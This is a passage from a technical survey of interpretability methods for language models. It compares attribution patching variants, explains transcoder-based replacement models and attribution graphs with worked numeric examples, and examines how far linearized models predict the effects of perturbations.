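| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On average, RelP ties with plain EAP on the benchmark, although Arora and colleagues describe it as the best method. RelP was better on the difficult science questions and worse on the easy ones and on multiple choice. They also reported only the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a slight advantage.

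The tie doesn't contradict the correlation study. On indirect objects, EAP already scores 0.01, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The benchmark also depends only on which edges a method ranks highest. Rankings can stay accurate despite large errors in the scores, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites attribution patching's near-top results on MIB as confirmation that it approximates causal interventions well, but those results only confirm that it selects good circuits.

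### Changing the stop-gradients

Different freezing rules might produce different circuits. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, using prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". Like Arora and colleagues, they froze normalization, GELU and attention. They then varied two other choices.

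One question was whether a neuron's score should include effects that pass through later MLPs. Putting stop-gradients on all the other MLPs leaves only the effects that travel through attention and the residual stream. The 50 highest-scoring neurons with stop-gradients and the 50 highest-scoring without them had 42 in common, but the top 1,024 had only 356 in common.

Researchers also choose whether to multiply the slope by the neuron's full activation, as if comparing it with zero, or by its change between two prompts. This choice mattered much less. The top 50 neurons came out in the same order either way, and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same.

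Yao and colleagues also ran integrated gradients, which doesn't freeze anything, with eight steps. The two methods, integrated gradients and RelP, agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. RelP took about 40 seconds per token position on one GPU, while the integrated-gradient variants took about two minutes.

The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head, and all 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 under every version. Holding the circuit at its average activations removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Giving it the activations from a prompt whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, such as "guards" instead of "guard", moved the preference 83 percent of the way to its value for that prompt. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73 and 82 percent. The circuit failed on sentences with an adverb added just before the verb.

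This is good evidence that the most important neurons don't depend much on the stop-gradients, at least for one simple task in a small model. It isn't a clean test of RelP as a way to build circuits, because Yao and colleagues added by hand a few neurons that other methods had identified, and then dropped, one at a time, the three neurons whose removal made the least difference. They also covered only one route through the network and left out a second, weaker head that carries some of the same information.

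### Different methods, different circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with RelP on a larger scale, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and found much less agreement between them. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selected the 10 percent of units with the highest scores. The circuit for the task consisted of the units selected on at least half of the prompts.

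The study measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23 on average when the units were attention heads and MLPs, and by 0.16 when they were neurons. EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

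Circuit size probably explains part of the difference from Yao and colleagues' results. By the same measure, their two lists overlapped by 0.72 for the top 50 neurons but only 0.21 for the top 1,024. Ten percent of all neurons is more than 20,000 per prompt, and many of these come from the part of the ranking where methods disagree.

The two methods also used different operating points. The study computed RelP's slopes on the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this difference rather than from freezing.

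The study tested how much each circuit mattered by setting all its units to zero and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. For neurons, ablating the circuits found by EAP-IG or RelP reduced accuracy more than ablating the random sets did, by about half of the model's original accuracy. For heads and MLPs, this extra loss was 56 percent with EAP-IG and only 11 percent with RelP.

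EAP-IG's apparently clear win needs some care to interpret. In the two Gemma 2 models, more than 90 percent of the units in its circuits were MLPs, and the circuits contained most of the MLPs in the network. Too few MLPs were left over to build a random comparison set of the same make-up. Removing most of a model's MLPs would probably also hurt performance on almost any task.

### Does the circuit stay the same from prompt to prompt?

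The share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit depends on the size of the units. For heads and MLPs, the median share was 89 percent with EAP-IG and 78 percent with RelP. For neurons, it was about 4 percent with either method, so the important neurons mostly changed from one prompt to the next.

The larger units recur so often partly because they are useful for many tasks. With the heads and MLPs that EAP-IG selected, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. For neurons, it was 29 points with EAP-IG and 27 with RelP, so the neurons were much more specific to their task. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

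These findings are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues averaged scores over prompts with the same grammatical template, and agreement was not one of the six tasks in the later study. But a circuit that works on average doesn't necessarily describe any particular prompt.

For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also built EAP-IG circuits from learned features for the indirect object task in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating the top 10 percent of features for each prompt separately cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The paper concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name change from prompt to prompt.

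## How does a replacement model make the MLP layers traceable?

A replacement model substitutes a transcoder for each MLP, which is a sparse network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's units, called features, are usually easier to interpret than neurons. If researchers also freeze attention and normalization, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, so they can trace an output back through the MLP layers one feature at a time.

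### Frozen gates give a matrix without units

Freezing alone makes an MLP linear. If g is the vector of gate values on the prompt, a gated MLP with frozen gates computes

MLP(x) = (g ⊙ xV) W₂ = x · V diag(g) W₂

Here diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal, so the last three factors multiply out to a single matrix.

The matrix predicts the frozen layer's output, but it doesn't divide the computation into parts a person could name. Many sets of intermediate units give the same matrix, since V diag(g) Q and Q⁻¹W₂ have the same product for any invertible matrix Q. The model's own neurons are one such set, but SiLU is almost never exactly zero, so thousands of them contribute to every output. Many neurons are also hard to interpret. If a neuron activates on both French text and baseball scores, knowing that it raised the "Rome" logit doesn't reveal much about how the model chose "Rome".

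The frozen connections also apply to only one prompt, because a neuron's effect on a later neuron depends on gate values that change from prompt to prompt.

### What a transcoder learns

A transcoder for one MLP computes

z = f(x W_enc + b_enc)

m̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The MLP's input is x, the features' activations are z, and the estimate of the MLP's output is m̂. Each feature has an encoder vector, a column of W_enc that determines which inputs activate it. It also has a decoder vector, a row of W_dec that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The function f sets most activations to zero. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) is an early paper on tracing circuits this way, and Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs in essentially the same way.

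A transcoder can give separate features to French and baseball because it has far more features than the MLP has neurons. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, each layer of GPT-2 Small gets 49,152 features, 16 times its number of neurons, and only about 79 are active on an average token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) interprets a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits its decoder vector raises or lowers most.

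Transcoders also simplify the connections. Leaving normalization aside, a feature s contributes to the input of a later feature t, through the residual stream, the amount

zₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

where dₛ is the decoder vector of s and eₜ the encoder vector of t. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out, only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second comes from the transcoder's weights. Features that describe only the activations, without replacing the MLP, lack this advantage. Their connections pass through the MLP's own nonlinearity, which is why He and colleagues had to freeze its factor in their Othello model. Shi and colleagues add that the fixed factor describes the transcoder, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP.

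Researchers usually draw a separate graph for each prompt, with only the features active on it, instead of using these fixed weights as one wiring diagram for every prompt. A single diagram would include many accidental connections, because millions of features share one residual stream and nearly every pair has some nonzero weight. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of weights against about 150 million tokens of text and found that, even among the largest, many connected features that were never active together.

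### Features that write to several layers

A model often repeats or amplifies the same information over many layers. Per-layer transcoders then need a separate feature for it in each layer, which makes the graph long. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen.

They shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

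z⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(x⁽ˡ⁾ W_enc⁽ˡ⁾)

m̂⁽ˡ⁾ = z⁽¹⁾ W_dec⁽¹→ˡ⁾ + z⁽²⁾ W_dec⁽²→ˡ⁾ + … + z⁽ˡ⁾ W_dec⁽ˡ→ˡ⁾

JumpReLU leaves its input unchanged above a learned threshold θ and outputs zero below it. The seven Copenhagen features became a few in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide a chain of steps that the original model performs.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σₗ ‖m̂⁽ˡ⁾ − m⁽ˡ⁾‖²

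L_sparsity = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖ · zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error in every layer. The second penalizes active features. Dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer l joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Without the length of D, training could reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge. The tanh levels off, so the penalty roughly counts active features instead of adding up their sizes. If c‖D‖ is 1, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.10 to the sum, an activation of 3 adds 0.995, and an activation of 6 adds almost exactly 1. A penalty proportional to the activation would be twice as large for an activation of 6 as for an activation of 3, which would push large activations down.

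The extra decoder vectors take memory and computing time. In a 17-layer model, a feature in the first layer has 17 decoder vectors, and the average feature has nine. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours.

### Running the model on transcoders alone

The most direct test is to replace every MLP with its reconstruction, leave attention and normalization unchanged, and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. They excluded easy cases by selecting prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 percent.

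The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 percent, with 235 active per token. These errors matter because they accumulate: each layer's transcoder receives a residual stream altered by earlier errors, and it was not trained on such inputs.

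A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so researchers correct it separately for each prompt.

### Three steps to the local replacement model

The correction begins with a run of the original model on the prompt, which records its activations. The local replacement model then takes three steps to build:

1. Substitute transcoder features for the MLPs.
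2. Hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the MLP's recorded output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant.

If an MLP outputs (2.0, 1.0) on the prompt and the transcoder gives (1.8, 1.3), the constant is (0.2, −0.3). Like a fixed source in the Twente chapter's linear equivalent circuit, it makes the totals correct at the operating point but does not respond to changes. In the graph, it appears as an error node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

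With the constants in place, every logit exactly matches the original model's. As with Golden's matrices, the exact match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't measure the quality of the transcoder. The logits would still match if the transcoder always output zero, because the error nodes would then contain the MLPs' entire output.

The only remaining nonlinearities are the features' activation functions, so everything between one feature's activation and the next feature's input is linear. The network can still respond nonlinearly to a change that makes a feature cross its threshold.

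### From paths to an edge weight

An edge in the attribution graph gives the direct contribution of one node to another node's input. A source feature's decoder vector can reach the target along many routes. At each layer, it either stays in the residual stream, which multiplies it by the identity matrix, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Multiplying the steps along a path p gives one matrix π_p, which also includes any division by a frozen normalization denominator. The edge weight is

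A(s → t) = zₛ · Σ_p dₛ π_p eₜ

For a cross-layer transcoder, the sum also runs over the layers before the target that the source writes to. It excludes paths through other features, because the graph shows those as several edges in a row.

In this example, a source has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0.5), and a target has encoder vector (1, −0.5). One head between them attends to its own position with weight 0.6 and has the OV matrix diag(0.5, 1). The denominator is 1 before the head, for simplicity, and 2 before the target. The head turns the decoder vector (1, 0.5) into 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5), or (0.3, 0.3).

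| Path | Vector that arrives | Divided by 2 | Times the encoder | Times activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Attention head | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.15, 0.15) | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Total | (1.3, 0.8) | (0.65, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The edge weight is 0.90. The head accounts for a sixth of it, but the edge doesn't show why the head attended where it did.

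In practice, one backward pass from the target's input, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators, sums all the paths at once and gives every edge into that target. A full graph needs one such pass for each active feature. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), this took 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about an image. To save time on long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the logits and work backwards through the most influential features first.

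### A feature that switches off

The edges into a target add up to its total input, called its preactivation. If other sources contribute 0.30 to the target in the example, its preactivation is 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20. JumpReLU passes this value through unchanged if the threshold is below 1.20.

If the source's activation halves from 2 to 1, the edge shrinks to 0.45 and the linear forecast for the target is 0.75. But if the target feature's threshold is 1.0, the feature switches off, and its activation falls by 1.20 to 0 instead of by the predicted 0.45. Everything downstream then loses the feature's whole contribution.

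The forecast is exact until the source's activation drops to 1.56, a fall of 22 percent, and then abruptly becomes wrong. In a diode, the error grows gradually, and the squared term can be used to detect it early. Here the slope is exactly 1 above the threshold, so the second derivative at the operating point is zero and the warning ratio R would also be zero. The gap between the preactivation and the threshold, 0.20 in this case, is more informative. Choosing between tangent and frozen slopes doesn't help either, because both are 1 for an active JumpReLU feature. The two slopes still differ in attention and normalization, where the edges use frozen slopes.

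The forecast of 0.75 is still correct for the preactivation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models, gives this as a reason to decompose the preactivation instead of the activation. The preactivation is an exact sum of its sources, and it remains informative when the feature is off.

Inactive features can also switch on. A feature with a preactivation of 0.95 and a threshold of 1.0 doesn't appear in the graph, but a rise of 0.1 would give it an activation of 1.05. Inactive features can also be central to an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known people suppress features for "can't answer". To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. The team found these features by comparing prompts about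 Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. An edge weight measures one step. To measure a node's importance through all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total coming into each node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

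B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers one-step paths, A² covers two-step paths, and so on, so each entry of B is the combined strength of all paths between two nodes.

In the example, suppose the 0.30 comes from an error node. The target then gets 75 percent of its input from the source and 25 percent from the error node. Suppose also that the "Rome" logit gets 60 percent of its input from the target, 10 percent directly from the source and 30 percent from a second error node. The source's influence on the logit is 0.10 directly plus 0.60 × 0.75 through the target, for a total of 0.55.

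The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence. It then does the same for edges, with a cutoff of about 98 percent. This typically leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges. The choice of cutoffs is subjective. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) both use 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for edges. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different node cutoffs for one prompt, which the model completes with an acronym. The completeness score in the last column measures how much of the nodes' input the graph accounts for.

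| Node cutoff | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90 percent | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80 percent | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70 percent | 27 | 0.58 |

Influence ignores signs. If a logit receives +3 from one feature and −2.9 from another, each counts as about half of its input, although together they raise it by only 0.1. This keeps visible the cancelling paths that attribution patching can miss. But influence can only be used to rank nodes, not to predict how much, or in which direction, removing one would move the output.

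### Replacement and completeness scores

The local replacement model always matches the original, so researchers can't use the match to tell how much of the computation its features account for. Two scores measure this by comparing the features with the error nodes.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. If the source feature in the example gets all its input from a token, the error nodes' influence is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45. The remaining 0.55 comes from the tokens, so the replacement score is 0.55.

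The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence. In the example, the shares are 0.70 for the logit, 0.75 for the target and 1 for the source, with weights of 1, 0.60 and 0.55. The completeness score is therefore 1.70 / 2.15, or 0.79. It is higher because an error in one node's input doesn't reduce the shares for the other nodes.

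Ameisen and colleagues give a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a graph from their 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. These scores come from a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", although Shi and colleagues cite them as results for the 18-layer model. The averages over many prompts also favour cross-layer transcoders.

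The replacement and completeness scores can react very differently to the same problem. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact stored in a model's weights and kept using the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on related prompts that the edit shouldn't affect. A high completeness score is therefore weak evidence that the features capture the step a researcher cares about, especially since error nodes can hide that step.

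Published scores aren't always comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the versions of the scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. These give credit only to features that the user has sorted into groups, so they also depend on how much of the graph the user has labelled.

### Open-source tools and what they found

Anthropic hasn't released its own transcoders, but participants in its fellowship program wrote an open-source library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. The library finds graphs, displays them and lets users change features to test a hypothesis. According to circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, transcoders are available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models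 of up to 27 billion. The larger Qwen and Gemma models have only per-layer transcoders.

A joint report by several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. Two attempts to improve on per-layer transcoders had surprising results:

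- Adding a direct linear connection from the transcoder's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error but generally not the errors' share of influence. The connection probably passes earlier errors along.
- Further training to match the original model's predictions reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

So a transcoder can imitate the model's output better while explaining slightly less of it. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, found that training on the replacement score itself was unstable. They used their library to train a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2.

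Goodfire tested the method on a task whose circuit other researchers had already worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. The graph contained features that promote larger numbers, but many of them were narrow. One had an effect only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14, and another only when they were 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The known circuit of neurons was cleaner, possibly because the researchers who found it averaged over many prompts, while Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt.

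Graphs have been more useful for finding intermediate steps. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen 3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features fed into features that promote "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the correct article less likely. On prompts that a model got wrong, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. Both effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, which supports the two-step path in the graph.

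Yang and colleagues extended the method to images with Gemma 3 4B. They gave the model a picture of Mars, suppressed the "Mars" features and activated "Earth" features taken from another graph, and the answer changed to Earth. They ran these experiments with the transcoders in place, so the result confirms a circuit in the replacement model but is only indirect evidence of one in Gemma. Their graphs also contained many near-duplicate visual features, and they suspect a cross-layer transcoder would reduce this duplication.

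### Are the features neurons after all?

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, keeping only neurons with large activations, and found that transcoders did better on every measure they tried. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question how much of this advantage is real. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found many features that closely match a single neuron.

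The comparison needs an encoder vector for each neuron, but a neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors, one for the gate and one for the value. When the gate g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the neuron's activation is close to the product gu, where u is the value. This product can be rewritten as

gu = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

A large positive activation therefore requires u + g to be large, and a large negative one requires u − g to be far below zero. So Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, whose encoders are the sum and the difference of the neuron's input vectors. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron.

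Neuron features are rare in early layers but account for more than half of all feature activations in late ones, from 58 percent in Gemma 3 1B to 83 percent in Gemma 3 27B. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40 percent of attribution graph nodes for all but one transcoder.

A replacement model can also use the MLP neurons themselves instead of transcoders. Keeping only the most active neurons worked badly on its own, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct each layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders. The reconstruction error was still much higher than with transcoders, so part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the output.

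Transcoders represent some things that neurons don't. For common pairs of adjacent words, the best transcoder feature activated on the right pair 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. But features that don't match a neuron are less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about 32,000 features from different random starting points, about 94 percent of the features that matched a neuron in one transcoder had a close match in another, compared with roughly 9 percent of the other features. Those other features also matched the MLP's tangent slopes poorly. Transcoders are trained to reproduce the MLP's output on ordinary text, and the loss doesn't require them to respond to a change as the MLP would.

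## How large a change can a linearized model predict?

The limit depends largely on how many layers come after the change. In GPT-2, linear predictions worked well for changes made just before the last layer. A change near the first layer can have almost no effect until it reaches a certain size, and then alter the output abruptly. Replacement models add another source of error, since a transcoder may respond differently from the MLP it replaces even to a small change. Researchers therefore need to compare the network's response with a linear prediction as the change grows, and to compare the effects of the same change in the original model and in the replacement.

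### Proportionality and additivity

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested both properties of a linear system, proportionality and additivity, in GPT-2-style models. Their main prompt was a list of capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is", and their output measure was the "Madrid" logit minus the "London" logit. They added εJ to the residual stream at one layer and token position, where J is a direction of length 1 and ε is the amplitude. If δy is the resulting change in the output measure and s is its slope near ε = 0, the two errors are

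nonlinearity = |δy(εJ) − sε| / |sε|

additivity error = |δy(εJ₁ + εJ₂) − δy(εJ₁) − δy(εJ₂)| / (|δy(εJ₁)| + |δy(εJ₂)|)

If the slope predicts a rise of 1.0 and the real rise is 0.85, the nonlinearity is 0.15. If two directions raise the measure by 0.6 and 0.4 separately but by 0.88 together, the additivity error is 0.12. For the diode biased at 1 mA, the nonlinearity and additivity error both reach 0.20 at about 9 mV.

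At the final token in layer 7, both errors stayed mostly below 0.20 over the amplitudes Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez plotted, and grew at larger amplitudes. The 0.20 level is only a visual reference line. The additivity test is slightly harder at the same ε, because the sum of two perpendicular directions is about 1.4 times as long as either one.

This range doesn't apply to other layers, because ε is an absolute length. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially across layers. In those models, the same ε is a proportionally larger change in an early layer than in a late one. The shape of the response also varied. Gradients predicted the measured effects well overall across many layers and positions, but the examples that Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez show include one strongly nonlinear response and one too weak to judge.

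Circuit tracing also multiplies effects along a path, which works only if each stretch of the network passes a change on linearly. In one test of this assumption, the disturbance that a change would cause at an intermediate layer was predicted, then injected into a clean run at that layer. The later layers were compared with those in a directly perturbed run. The mismatch was smallest for medium-sized changes and greater for large ones, where linearity failed, and for very small ones, which were hard to measure.

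### Changes just before the last layer

In activation patching, the prompt that supplies the replacement activations determines the size of the change. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez therefore also tested differences between prompts, using 20 pairs such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". They took the difference between the two residual streams at the final token, after the second-to-last block of GPT-2 Small, and added a multiple of it to the first prompt's stream. The gradient predicted the effect with a small median relative error over the amplitudes they tested.

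These conditions favour a linear prediction because only one block remains after the change. Nanda found gradients unreliable for the whole residual stream, even near the last layer, and attributed this to normalization. The prompts here differ only in the name of a country, so their residual streams probably point in similar directions, which would keep the error from normalization small.

Adding the full difference in an early layer had little effect, but this is not evidence for or against linearity. Both prompts end in "is", so the difference between their residual streams at that position is small until attention copies information about the country there.

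### Flat regions and sudden jumps

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts at the last token after the first layer and blended them in 50 steps. At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final activations had moved.

In Qwen2-0.5B, moving from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in" barely changed the output at first, then made it jump, then barely changed it again. Moving from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" changed the output at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, within which small changes have little effect on the output.

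A local slope poorly predicts the effect of a patch that crosses from one region to another. Suppose the output makes 5 percent of its total change in the first 40 percent of the blend, 90 percent in the middle fifth, and 5 percent in the last 40 percent. Extrapolating from the slope at the start gives an eighth of the full effect, while extrapolating from the slope in the middle gives 4.5 times the full effect. Integrated gradients can also miss a narrow jump that falls between its sample points. This might explain the method's large errors on factual statements in Zhang and Wang's tests, although they patched single attention heads rather than the whole stream.

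Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign while a blend crossed one boundary between regions, so the jumps don't come from a single unit crossing its threshold. The response was close to linear in models with random weights. The jumps became sharper with more training and, between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, with model size. Choosing similar prompts may help less in larger models, since Janiak and colleagues saw less difference between similar and dissimilar pairs in the larger Qwen2 models.

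Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the cause in GPT-2 Large by recording the response at successive layers. Each layer made the flat parts of the response flatter and the jump steeper. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, which fits the good predictions just before the last layer.

They then held either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs constant throughout the blend. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the flat regions completely, while doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference, even though softmax saturation could in principle produce the same shape. The regions also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so they don't require normalization. The MLPs' tangent slopes were much larger at the boundary than on either side.

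### Two directions at once

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested how changes combine across such a flat region. They used six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had reported Gemma as an exception to their results. They rotated the residual stream after an early layer, keeping its length constant, and measured the resulting disturbance in the second-to-last layer. The disturbance stayed near zero for small rotations and rose for larger ones.

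Some of the directions were contrastive, meaning that they came from the average difference between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, the researchers looked for the mixtures that just pushed the response past a threshold, and fitted the curve

(x / a₁)ᵖ + (y / a₂)ᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of change along the two directions, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. A linear network would give p = 2 if the two directions had perpendicular effects downstream. The value of p was about 2.0 for random directions but had a median of 2.3 for contrastive ones, so combining two contrastive directions was less effective than a linear network would predict.

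At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5 percent larger than at p = 2. For these directions, the flat region is a much bigger obstacle to linear prediction than the interaction between directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction, in which the network suppresses small disturbances but still responds to meaningful features. The other explanations they consider are that training simply made the network robust, and that later layers move unusual activations back towards the ones that normal text produces.

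### The same change in both models

Flat regions are also a challenge for replacement models. If MLPs produce them, a transcoder has to reproduce them in addition to matching the MLPs' outputs on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely a replacement model's responses to changes match the original model's.

They tested it on their 18-layer model by perturbing one token position in the original and in the local replacement model. They froze the attention patterns in the original too, and the two models agreed exactly before the change. Features that had been inactive could still switch on. The researchers made three kinds of change:

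- They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. These are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.
- They added a random direction, which may fall where the model normally has little activity.
- They changed the activation of a feature in an earlier layer. They consider this the closest to what happens on ordinary text.

At each later layer, they subtracted the clean activations from the perturbed ones in each model and compared the two differences. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. A more detailed breakdown for the transcoder with 10 million features gives cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8.

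The cosine measures only direction, while the squared error also depends on length. If c is the cosine and k is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one, then

normalized squared error = 1 + k² − 2kc

A model that predicted no change at all would have an error of 1.

| Cosine | Predicted length / true length | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
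| 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.0 |

The figures for the first layer are therefore consistent with a prediction that has the right length but points about 37 degrees away from the true change, or with one that is 40 percent too short. Even after a single layer, the prediction is useful but not precise.

The errors compounded over further layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, while the error in magnitude became what Ameisen and colleagues call "catastrophic". Larger transcoders had worse errors in magnitude, even though they reconstruct the MLPs better on ordinary text. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones.

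### Why the magnitudes drift

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. As in the RMSNorm example, a frozen denominator doesn't grow when a change lengthens the residual stream vector, so the change has too large an effect on the next layer. These errors can build up over many layers.

Suppose each layer divides the stream by the stream's length and adds the result back, which lengthens the stream by 1. The stream starts at length 2, and a perturbation doubles its length to 4 without changing its direction.

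| | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Perturbed, original model | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Perturbed, frozen denominators | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

In the original model, the perturbed stream is always longer than the clean one by 2. With the denominators frozen at 2, 3 and 4, the gap grows from 2 to 5. The predicted direction is exactly right throughout and only the magnitude is wrong, much as in Ameisen and colleagues' results.

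The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The denominators are frozen regardless of transcoder size, so freezing alone doesn't explain why larger transcoders did worse. Flat regions suggest another possible cause. If the original MLPs suppress small disturbances and the transcoders don't, the replacement model would overestimate the effect by more with each layer.

### Evidence that the graphs still work

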